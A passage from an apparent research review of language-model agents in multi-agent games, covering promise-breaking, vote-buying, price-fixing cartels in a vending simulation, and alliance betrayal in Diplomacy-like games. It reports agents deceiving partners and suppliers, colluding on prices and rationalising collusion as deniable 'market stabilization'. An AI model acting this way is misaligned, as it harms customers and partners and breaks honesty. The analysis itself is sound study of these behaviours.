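Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.7 percent of their messages, compared with 21.7 percent for competing agents and 19.3 percent in mixed groups. Surprisingly, competing agents deceived less often than aligned ones, but they had also partly stopped talking and were hoarding resources. Counting false messages therefore misses partners that have stopped sharing.

Fabrication also rose two- to sevenfold between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran out of resources. This is one of the few results in which incentives worsened during a partnership instead of differing from the start. But resources grew scarcer as the rounds went on, so the result cannot separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of time. The simulation also used a single model and changed the game, the prompts and the form of communication all at once.

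### Messages and steadier play

Letting agents talk may help a partnership even if they often break their word. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents play ten rounds each, half of them with a one-sentence message before every move. The four models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. The four games used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders, and ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.

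The main measure was how often an agent's move differed from its previous one. Agents switched 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Joint cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

Much of the average comes from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, that behaved very strangely without messages. More than nine in ten Qwen agents switched on every move, even in Harmony, where switching could only hurt them. Messages mainly corrected this behavior in Qwen and Granite, reducing switching by 83 and 74 points. They reduced it by only 15 points for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3.

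Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games and replaced the latest message with irrelevant text. The irrelevant text steadied Falcon's next move about as much as the partner's real message did, but the real message had a larger effect on Qwen, so the content mattered there. For Gemma and Granite, a selfish message could make play more or less steady than one about mutual benefit, depending on whether the partner had just cooperated.

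The researchers also tested Qwen and Falcon in the prisoner's dilemma and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of message. When they removed this pattern while Qwen chose its moves, switching rose from 6 to 70 percent. They did not check whether removing a random pattern had the same effect, so the increase may not be specific to what the messages meant.

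None of these measurements shows whether an agent kept the promises in its messages. GPT-5.2 would count as perfectly stable in the Diner's Dilemma, even though it announced one dish and ordered the other round after round.

### Promises under a manager and deals for votes

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied what agents could gain from a promise and who could see the consequences of breaking it. Five agents played a public goods game for twenty rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In some versions, one agent was a manager who saw every contribution and could fine or reward the others. The researchers counted a promise as broken when the contribution missed the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent.

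Alibaba's Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 percent of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. The paper's text gives this figure for a version without communication, where no agent could have promised anything. A caption gives it for all the experiments, which is more plausible. When agents had only public messages and no manager, Qwen broke 33.5 percent of its promises. Adding a manager raised the share of rounds in which Qwen contributed from 0 percent to between 56 and 76 percent, but it still broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises.

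Most other models kept their promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished. When fined agents did not learn who had fined them and the other agents saw nothing, the rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok 3. It stayed at 0 for DeepSeek V3 and at about 21 percent for Qwen. The manager could impose the same fines in every version, so the agents that broke more promises may have done so because they no longer saw others punished. However, the changes are small, and Seyedin and colleagues, who ran each setup only five times, warn against relying on differences of a few points.

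Paying the manager a salary had a clearer effect. Agents voted for a manager every five rounds and could privately offer each other rewards for votes. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen made such offers. When the manager earned 5 extra tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Grok also made them, and Qwen's offers more than doubled, from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds. GPT-4o made none with or without the salary.

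Agents fulfilled only 18 percent of these deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward. The voter broke 39 percent and the manager broke 33 percent. The rules did not penalize breaking a deal, unlike the enforceable contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. A manager that had already won the vote saved tokens by withholding the reward, and its next election was five rounds away.

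## Price agreements between agents that run competing businesses

An agent that sold its vote in the last experiment waited at most a few rounds for its reward. Price agreements between competing sellers have to last much longer, and each seller can break them on any day it sets its prices. Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version of Andon Labs' simulation, gives agents a simulated year to make and break such agreements.

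Each agent runs its own machine next to its rivals' machines and is judged only on its own final bank balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are. They can also complain to a simulated management, which, Inc. Russia reports, accepted complaints but never intervened. The agents therefore have to enforce any agreement themselves.

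### The round of July 2026

The $2.15 price floor described at the start comes from a round of six games between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight after Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

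Opus was also an unreliable partner. It tried to divide the market by product category, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. Shi and colleagues would call this premeditated deception. Over the round, Opus broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi one.

These totals are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model made. A model that breaks eleven of twenty agreements is more reliable than one that breaks both of its two. The totals also depend on how Andon Labs counts price cuts made in response to another agent's cut. Opus went below the agreed floor when it matched the price of $2.14, but only because Sol had already done so. Counting that as a second broken agreement would make a model that cooperates as long as its partner does look like one that breaks agreements unprovoked.

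### What it would take to stop a seller from undercutting

The earlier two-seller example extends to three machines that together sell 90 bottles a day, at the same wholesale cost of $1.50. It assumes that buyers always go to the cheapest machine, which seems close to true for water, given what happened to Opus's sales. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If only one drops to $2.14, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, which is $38.10 more.

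Whether this pays in the end depends on what the rivals do the next day. The table assumes that all three sellers then charge the same price.

| Price after the rivals reply | Each seller's daily profit | Daily loss compared with $2.15 | Days until the $38.10 is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.14 | $19.20 | $0.30 | 127 |
| $1.80 | $9.00 | $10.50 | 4 |
| $1.50 | $0 | $19.50 | 2 |

In July, Opus responded by matching its rival's price. Matching wins back a seller's customers but hardly punishes the rival, which keeps nearly everything it gained for about four months. A price war is a much stronger deterrent, but it costs the seller that starts it as much as it costs the rival. In this example, a seller that drops to $1.50 instead of matching $2.14 gives up $19.20 a day.

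In general, if *n* sellers share the market equally and it takes *d* days for the others to notice and respond, undercutting earns roughly *n* − 1 extra days' profit for each of those days. The rivals can deter it only if they hold the cheat to zero profit for at least

d × (n − 1)

days. Three sellers who notice after a day need two days of zero profit, and if they notice only after a week, they need two weeks. Larger cartels need longer punishments. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel in an earlier Arena game. With four sellers, every day of undetected cheating would call for three days without profit.

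The price floor is also hard to maintain at the end of the year, because no days remain to punish an agent that undercuts it. If the agents reason ahead, the unravelling argument extends to earlier days.

A fine could replace the price war as the punishment for cheating. If management caught half of all cheats, a fine of just over $76 would cancel the expected gain of $38.10. But Sol was asking management to enforce a cartel, and a competent authority would fine the sellers for making the agreement itself.

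Opus found a way to pressure one rival at a time. Inc. Russia reports that Opus began selling goods wholesale to its competitors, offered discounts only to those that kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened those that refused with a price war. The discount is a side offer, as described earlier. Suppose it is worth ten cents a bottle to a rival that sells 30 bottles a day. Losing the discount would cost the rival $3 a day, so it would take 13 days to cancel the gain from one day of undercutting. This is slower than a price war, but it costs Opus only the profit on its wholesale trade and doesn't harm the third seller.

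### Whether the cartels paid

Claude Opus 5's record score and its broken truces came from different tests, but press reports on the July round sometimes mix them up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mentions both in the same sentence, as if they came from the same games. The record of about $11,182 is an average of five solo runs, and Andon Labs lists it on the leaderboard for the single-agent version. Opus broke the truces in the Arena, where it had rivals and finished second with about $7,000.

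The table shows both kinds of result and adds the next round, from September. The July Arena figures come from TechFeed's summary of another outlet's article, and the September figures come from Andon Labs.

| Model | Round | Average alone | Arena balance | Arena as a share of solo result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
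| Kimi K3 | July | – | about $3,200 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

None of the September models colluded, yet together they earned about $26,600 in an average Arena game, compared with about $17,600 for the three July models. Overall, they also kept at least as large a share of their solo earnings. If the July cartels had protected profits well, the July models would more likely have done better than the September ones. However, the later models may be better at running a business, and nobody knows what the July models would have earned without agreements. The cartels may well have achieved little, since an agreement that breaks the next morning has little effect on prices.

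Opus broke the most agreements but didn't win either. The $400 gap between it and Sol is too small to mean much, because even averaged over five solo runs, Opus's balance has a margin of error of about $2,100 in either direction.

### The same game with different models

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels in the Arena, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five later games between Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. However, GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in earlier Arena games against Opus 4.7, so its refusals in these five games don't show that it always refuses.

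Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but it is not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the two models had the same tendency to collude.

Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination, so it must have sent over twelve times as many coordination emails.

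Fable 5's written reasoning contains one of the few hints of how an agent's attitude to an agreement changes during a game. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival called Owen because "we're both getting squeezed by penny wars". It reasoned that the agreement could pass for "market stabilization", with plausible deniability, and that at worst Owen would ignore the proposal.

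In prisoner's dilemma terms, the price war had pushed both sellers towards P, the payoff for mutual defection, and an agreement could return them to R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Fable 5 dropped its objection to price-fixing when price-fixing would have been most useful, as one would expect from an opportunistic agent. But this was only one run, and the model may have contradicted itself for another reason, such as losing track of what it had written earlier.

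Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easy the behavior is to detect, not on how much harm it does. Another possible explanation is that fraud has a clear name and an obvious victim, while a price agreement resembles ordinary business correspondence unless someone identifies it as a cartel.

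Opus 5.5's refusals to collude, mentioned at the start, came from the September round. The model evidently recognized the opportunity, so a failure to think of price-fixing can't explain its record. Opus 5 had colluded throughout the July round under the same kind of scoring. The two models faced different rivals, which could account for some of the change, but a difference in training is the more likely explanation.

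### How much the setting explains

The Arena gives agents nearly every reason to collude and cheat. Their only goal is money, no authority punishes them, and customers appear as sales figures. An agent told to maximize its bank balance could reasonably conclude that its operator wanted it to fix prices. The agents also know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

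Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that current models do, Inc. Russia reports. This is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't help predict what the same agents would do with real customers, an instruction to obey the law and a manager who answers complaints. The researchers regard the benchmark as a source of individual observations rather than a sound way to rank models by reliability.

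*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model sellers in a continuous double auction, where sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when the two meet. The experiments separately varied whether the sellers could talk to each other, which models played, and whether the sellers were under outside pressure, such as oversight or an urgent message from a superior. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate. Their tendency to collude also differed between models and changed with outside pressure.

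Communication has a similar role in the Arena, where the agents need email to agree on a price. The effect of outside pressure matters more for interpreting the July round. If oversight changes how sellers behave, a simulation whose management never responds shows how agents act without supervision, and they could act quite differently with it.

### Whether breaking a cartel is a fault

Sol's price cut was a defection and a broken promise, but the promise was to overcharge customers. In the three-seller example, the effects of the first day can be added up:

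| Who is affected | Change on the first day |
|---|---|
| The seller that undercuts | +$38.10 |
| The two rivals together | −$39.00 |
| Customers | +$0.90 |

On that day, the defector takes money from its partners, and customers get almost none of it. Customers benefit much only if the price keeps falling. At $1.80 a bottle, they would save $31.50 a day compared with the agreed price, but if a rival only matches $2.14, they are barely better off. Whether Sol's defection did any good therefore depends on what happened next.

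One could argue that an agent owes nothing to its partners in a cartel. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, and competition authorities in the United States and the European Union offer leniency to the first member that reports one. An agent that joins a cartel and later reconsiders should lower its prices. On this view, Opus was wrong to make the 11 agreements it broke, and breaking them shouldn't count against it.

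The argument justifies leaving a cartel, but not the way Sol left. An agent could tell its partners that it was withdrawing and then lower its prices, and customers would gain just as much. Sol told the others that its price floor would benefit everyone and then immediately undercut it, which suggests that it wanted the agreement mainly to keep its rivals' prices high. An agent could use the same trick in a partnership that harms nobody, for example by agreeing to share the cost of a delivery with another operator and never paying.

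Andon Labs' findings on different models show that an agent's willingness to collude and its willingness to deceive do not always go together, so they should be judged separately.

| | Deceived others to gain an advantage | Little or no deception found |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in cartels | Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Did not | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.5 in the five games with Fable 5 |

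The three models that refused to collude in September all lied to their suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. An operator who checked them only for price-fixing would have missed this. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so slips of memory don't count. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a price of $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

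## Alliances of three or more agents, where a better offer is always possible

An agent that leaves an alliance may get a better offer from a third party, whereas a seller that breaks a price agreement has to compete alone afterwards. Between two agents, the threat of never cooperating again deters defection. An abandoned ally can still make that threat, but it deters much less once the defector has a new partner.

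### Dividing the gains among three agents

Suppose three delivery agents, A, B and C, work in the same city. Any two of them can earn 12 a day by sharing a route, and an agent on its own earns nothing. A and B join up and take 6 each. C then offers B 7 and keeps 5. B accepts, which leaves A with nothing, so A offers C 6 and keeps 6. C accepts, and B, now left out, can make a new offer. Each agent that switched partners earned more by doing so, even though the amount a pair can earn never changed.

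An alliance of all three agents can end the bidding if it earns enough. The core is the set of divisions of a group's gains that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. If any pair can earn 12 without the third agent and all three together earn 18, then taking 6 each gives every pair 12, so the equal split is in the core. It is the only division in the core, because if one agent took more than 6, the other two would have less than 12 between them and would do better to leave.

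If the total falls to 15, the core is empty. Every agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so under any division the amounts the pairs receive add up to 2 × 15 = 30. They would have to add up to at least 3 × 12 = 36 to keep every pair from leaving. At least one pair therefore receives 10 or less and can gain 2 or more by leaving. Giving A and B 7 each keeps that pair from leaving, but C is left with 1, so A and C have 8 between them when they could earn 12.

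For a total V and a pair's earnings *w*, the same sum gives 2V ≥ 3*w*, or

V ≥ 1.5*w*

An alliance that earns 18 can therefore break when *w* rises from 12 to 13, because it would then need to earn 19.5 to hold together, even though it still earns 18.

When the core is empty, some pair can always gain by leaving the current agreement, but it won't necessarily leave. An agent that gives up a share of 5 for a share of 6 could end up with nothing if its new partner then accepts another offer, so a cautious agent might prefer to stay.

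### When single agents move and when groups do

An arrangement is in the core if no group of agents would do better by leaving together. It is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather work alone or join another existing group, whether or not that group wants it. An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the three agents earn 15 together and every group has to split its earnings equally.

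| Arrangement | Payoffs | Nash-stable | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 5, 5, 5 | Yes, since an agent that leaves alone gets 0 | No, since two can leave together for 6 each |
| A and B together, C alone | 6, 6, 0 | No, since C would rather join them for 5 | Yes, since C can offer neither of them more than 6 |

The alliance of A and B is in the core only because of the equal-split rule. If C could offer B 7, as it did earlier, the alliance would break. An operator could therefore make alliances more durable by fixing how partners share their earnings, though this would leave C with nothing.

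### A guarantee and what it assumes

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to guarantee stable coalitions among language-model agents. In their model, each agent has a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's score for each skill is that of its best member. The group's value is the average of its three scores minus a coordination cost of 0.15*k*^1.3 for *k* members, and the members split this value equally.

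Agents moving one at a time provably reach a Nash-stable arrangement under several conditions. If two groups would give an agent different payoffs, those payoffs must differ by at least some minimum gap, and the agent's margin of error must be less than half that gap. Replacing a group member with a more skilled one must never lower the group's value. Every move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the total value of all the groups. Since that total can't rise forever, the moves eventually stop.

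The models in the experiment did not meet these conditions. The minimum gap was about 0.08, so the margin of error had to be below 0.04, but Guo and colleagues estimated margins between 0.14 and 0.22. They therefore offer a weaker result, which is that if agents usually give the same answer when asked the same question twice, the chance of a stable arrangement should be at least 35 percent. That figure is based partly on a quantity they estimated from the experiment.

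The experiment used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, one agent could change groups, and a run ended when no agent preferred another group or after thirty rounds. With a plain prompt, 41.8 percent of runs ended in a Nash-stable arrangement. A prompt to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 percent, and one that led the agent through skills, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 percent. With that last prompt, the share of runs that ended in a stable arrangement fell from 82.3 percent with four agents to 57.2 percent with ten.

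The researchers judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, and the answers don't match the payoffs. By the paper's formula and skill scores, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger group. All six agents would have done best alone, yet the average group had about two members. The 73.2 percent figure therefore measures how often the agents were content with their groups, not how often they had no better option.

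Neither result guarantees that an alliance will survive a change in preferences, because the proof assumes that preferences stay fixed while the agents move. If the skill scores or costs change afterwards and the conditions still hold, the agents will settle again, but possibly in different groups. If the conditions fail, they may never settle. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a strong agent and a weak agent have only a single skill. The weak agent wants to join the strong one because it earns 0.25 alone and 0.32 together. The strong agent wants to leave because it earns 0.85 alone and 0.32 together. Since joining needs no consent in this model, the weak agent follows the strong one indefinitely. Guo and colleagues leave agents whose abilities change over time to future work.

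### So Long Sucker: an alliance that has to end

John Nash, the mathematician after whom Nash stability is named, helped design a parlor game around alliances that cannot last. Hausner, Nash and colleagues write in *So Long Sucker* that winning requires a series of temporary agreements that nobody can enforce. Four players take turns placing colored chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. A player without chips has to beg for one or drop out, and the last player left wins. Because only one player can win, the winner must eventually betray the allies they needed to survive.

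*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), a self-published study, reports 162 games and 15,736 decisions by four models. In 146 of the games, different models played each other. The table shows the share each model won, with figures from a later article that has the same main title.

| Model | 3 chips each, about 17 turns | 5 chips each | 7 chips each, about 55 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
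| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The ranking reversed as the games got longer, but it is uncertain how completely. The first article reports that Gemini won 90 percent of the longest games and GPT-OSS won 10 percent. These figures are multiples of ten, so they could come from as few as ten games.

Gemini often won by offering to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them once the other players were out, then declared the bank closed. The study gives the timing of only one closure, so it doesn't show when betrayals usually came. In that case, Gemini closed the bank on turn 17, just before it won. Like Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games, it waited until its ally no longer had the chips or the time to retaliate.

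In sixteen further games, four copies of Gemini played each other, and the bank did not appear. The copies talked about taking fair turns, and "rotation" was mentioned 377 times, compared with 12 in the mixed games. The study concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects the favor to be returned and exploits players it sees as weak. The study also reports that each copy won about a quarter of the games, which adds little support because four identical players would win equally often however badly they treated each other. Each game also had to have one winner, so the copies must have stopped taking fair turns at some point.

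Members of the public then played 605 complete games, each against three models, and won 88.4 percent of them. When a model could eliminate a player, it chose another model 86 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 67 percent at the start of a game, when two of its three opponents were models. Each model would have done better by allying with the other two against the human, who was the likely winner.

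### Diplomacy: promises between seven powers

The board game Diplomacy has much more room for alliances to form and shift. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe in 1901, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. Combat uses no dice and each unit has a strength of one, so taking a defended province usually requires support from another unit, which may belong to an ally.

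Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play Diplomacy without special training. In their main test, the model being tested played France in all twenty games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral. They also tracked France's promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the next set of orders kept them. The table gives the percentage of promises broken.

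| Model | Stay out of a conflict | Defend or not attack | Attack jointly | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Overall, the models broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini) and 51.2 percent (Kimi) of their promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would hurt them most to keep, and break those. But an agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while support requires a correctly written order, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders as invalid. The list of possible orders also left out support for other powers' units, so agents had to work out those orders themselves. According to their instructions, they also had to write their orders without seeing the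 full negotiations. Some of the broken promises, particularly promises of support, may therefore be mistakes.

Checking only the next set of orders also misses slow betrayals. In one game, Kimi as France threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, withdrew both and let a French army into Tuscany. A year and a half later in game time, Kimi used that army to invade. Italy had made the concession to keep the peace, but it made an invasion easier and more tempting.

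In another game, Kimi played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. Kimi gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, but o3 took more of Kimi's territory on the next turn and later eliminated it. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But Kimi also played a different country in each game and had a more secure position in one of them, and either difference could explain the contrast.

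The researchers also found that when a model held more territory, it rated the other powers as less friendly, and that its ratings of them fell more than their ratings of it. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. A winning power needs its allies less and has more to gain by attacking them.

Claude also stands out in Duffy's earlier article for the technology publication Every, *AI Diplomacy* (2025), which describes games between eighteen models. Duffy describes o3 as scheming and manipulative, and Claude as often stubbornly choosing "peace over victory". According to Firstpost, o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated Claude and won. Xataka On adds that o3 kept up false alliances for more than forty turns, and that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat.

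These are highlights from a few games between models that their makers have since replaced, so they are only anecdotal evidence. In the delivery example, C had to pay B 7 to win it over, whereas o3 gave Claude only the promise of a draw. An outsider that lies can outbid any honest ally, unless the agent it wants to recruit discounts offers that nobody can enforce.

### Cooperate to Compete: the price of loyalty

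O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a simpler conquest game and ran it 1,136 times. Four players share a map of twelve territories and see only those they hold or border. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but the game does not enforce agreements. A player can also place troops on another player's territory to help an ally.

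O'Neill and colleagues trace one alliance from beginning to end. On turn 3, Yellow allied with Blue and hid that their objectives conflicted. It also allied with Green, then on turn 6 persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue betrayed Yellow in the middle of the game. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance by turn 14 to get more support, and attacked Blue on turn 17 to win. Yellow's private reasons show that it stayed only as long as Blue was useful, although the partnership was fairly durable if judged by the number of turns alone.

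The researchers then added one instruction to a single agent's prompt and left its opponents unchanged. They ran 162 games for each version. They counted a negotiation as deceptive if another model read the agent's private reasons and judged that the agent had misled its partner.

| Instruction | Games won | Promises kept | Deceptive negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
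| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| Propose deals that favor you | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask allies for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Keep one ally throughout | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | – | – |

The instruction to deceive raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. It quadrupled the share of deceptive negotiations but lowered the share of promises kept by only about eight points, so most of the extra deception must have been something other than broken promises. For example, an agent can hide its objective and still do everything it agreed to do.

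Agents also hardly needed to deceive to win. The agent that asked for troops won 50 games, three fewer than the deceptive one, and was about as honest and reliable as an agent without extra instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6 percent of a smaller set of 82 games. It kept 77.7 percent of its promises, compared with 70.2 percent for the average agent, but it also deceived more often than average. These results don't show what would happen if all four players were told to deceive, when each would presumably have more reason to doubt the others.

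Loyalty seems to have reduced the agent's wins. The agent with a single ally won 27 games, nine fewer than the agent with no extra instruction, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that dealing repeatedly with the same partner made the agent more reliable. A simpler explanation is the instruction itself, which told the agent to return to its ally every turn "regardless of circumstances".

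Forty people also played against the models. They won 41.5 percent of their games and kept 65.4 percent of their promises. The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference is statistically significant only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. People differed from the models more in what they promised than in how often they kept their promises. They offered troops in about one deal in sixteen, while the average agent did so in more than one in three. They also negotiated more often than the models did with opponents they attacked in the same game.

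### What games that reward betrayal can show

All three games are meant to have a single winner, which limits what a betrayal can reveal about an agent. An agent that turns on its last ally to win is pursuing the game's goal, and it might well keep a partnership in which both sides could go on earning. Choices that the rules leave open reveal more, such as whether to lie when an honest request for troops would work almost as well. Claude's refusal to betray is also informative because it goes against the game's incentives, but it doesn't by itself prove that Claude was acting on principle.

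The prompts encourage the same behavior as the rules. Duffy and colleagues told each model to "expand aggressively", and in *Cooperate to Compete* the action that opens a conversation is called "collude". O'Neill and colleagues argue that a harmless-looking game can lead a model to deceive in ways it would refuse to if asked directly. If so, behavior in these games is a poor guide to behavior in an ordinary business setting, though it shows what the models can do.

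Training data is a further problem. People have written about Diplomacy for decades, and much of that writing concerns when to stab an ally. A model can therefore know that Diplomacy players betray each other without having memorized any positions. Duffy and colleagues say the game resists memorization because it is so open-ended, which is true of particular positions. O'Neill and colleagues avoided real place names to reduce the influence of training data, but they told the agent in the prompt that it was playing a variant of Risk.

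Small changes to the game would help separate an agent's own tendencies from behavior the game requires. Experimenters could let two allies share a victory for the full prize and see whether agents that usually betray their last ally still do. They could present the same game as a dispute over delivery routes, without mentioning Risk or conquest. They could also use *Cooperate to Compete* to test an incentive shift directly. Halfway through a game, they could secretly give one ally a new objective that conflicts with its partner's, then compare how long the alliance lasts with how long alliances last in matched games where the new objective doesn't conflict.

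## What holds a partnership together: retaliation, reputation, mediators and contracts

In the alliance games, the only consequence an agent faced for breaking its word was the other players' reactions, and the same was true for sellers in the Arena. The simplest deterrent to defection is the partner's own response. It has to penalize defection but still let the agents return to cooperation, or a single bad round ends the partnership.

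### Retaliation, then forgiveness

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* describes a direct test of both parts. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro acted as firms that each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose. A firm that produced *x* while its rival produced *y* earned *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). If each firm considers only its own profit in the current round, both produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both cut output to 3.75, they earn 28.1 each. The agents began at 5. One cut its output in round 2, the other followed, and both had reached 3.75 by round 5.

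In round 6, the researchers overrode the second agent and raised its output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The first agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the second agent's output to 2.5 as an apology, and the first agent went back to 3.75.

Against a rival that produces 3.75, the defection earns 3.5 more than cooperating, while apologizing by producing 2.5 earns 6.25 less. An agent that had to apologize on this scale every time would lose by defecting, so forgiving it would not encourage further defections. The experiment doesn't show whether the first agent would have accepted a written apology, which would not have reduced the second agent's earnings.

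It was also a single demonstration, and the prompt may have produced the result. The one cooperative prompt printed in the paper is for a different game, and it tells the agent to match a partner that cooperates and punish one that exploits it. The retaliation was also mild. The first agent produced 5 in reply to the defection, which is close to what a purely selfish firm would have done, since producing about 4.7 would have earned it the most.

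Retaliation also requires an agent to know who defected. In games with more than two firms, the agents learned to cooperate when they could see each rival's output but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though a firm needs only the total to work out the price.

Some older models rarely or never cooperated again after a partner defected. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, whether the payoffs were in points, dollars or coins. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports a similar result from five-round games, in which a "fair" version of GPT cooperated only about 2 percent of the time after its partner had exploited it.

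However, GPT-4 had a good reason to keep defecting, because the scripted partner cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting in every round earned the most. When Akata and colleagues described the partner's strategy in advance, GPT-4 defected throughout. When they instead included one sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3 despite the partner's earlier defection.

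Other models have been more lenient. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do. Llama 2 played much like grim trigger against partners that defected often, but switched abruptly to unconditional cooperation when a partner defected less than 30 percent of the time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes two later models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, that cooperated after early defections as a signal to repair trust.

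### How much forgiveness a partnership can afford

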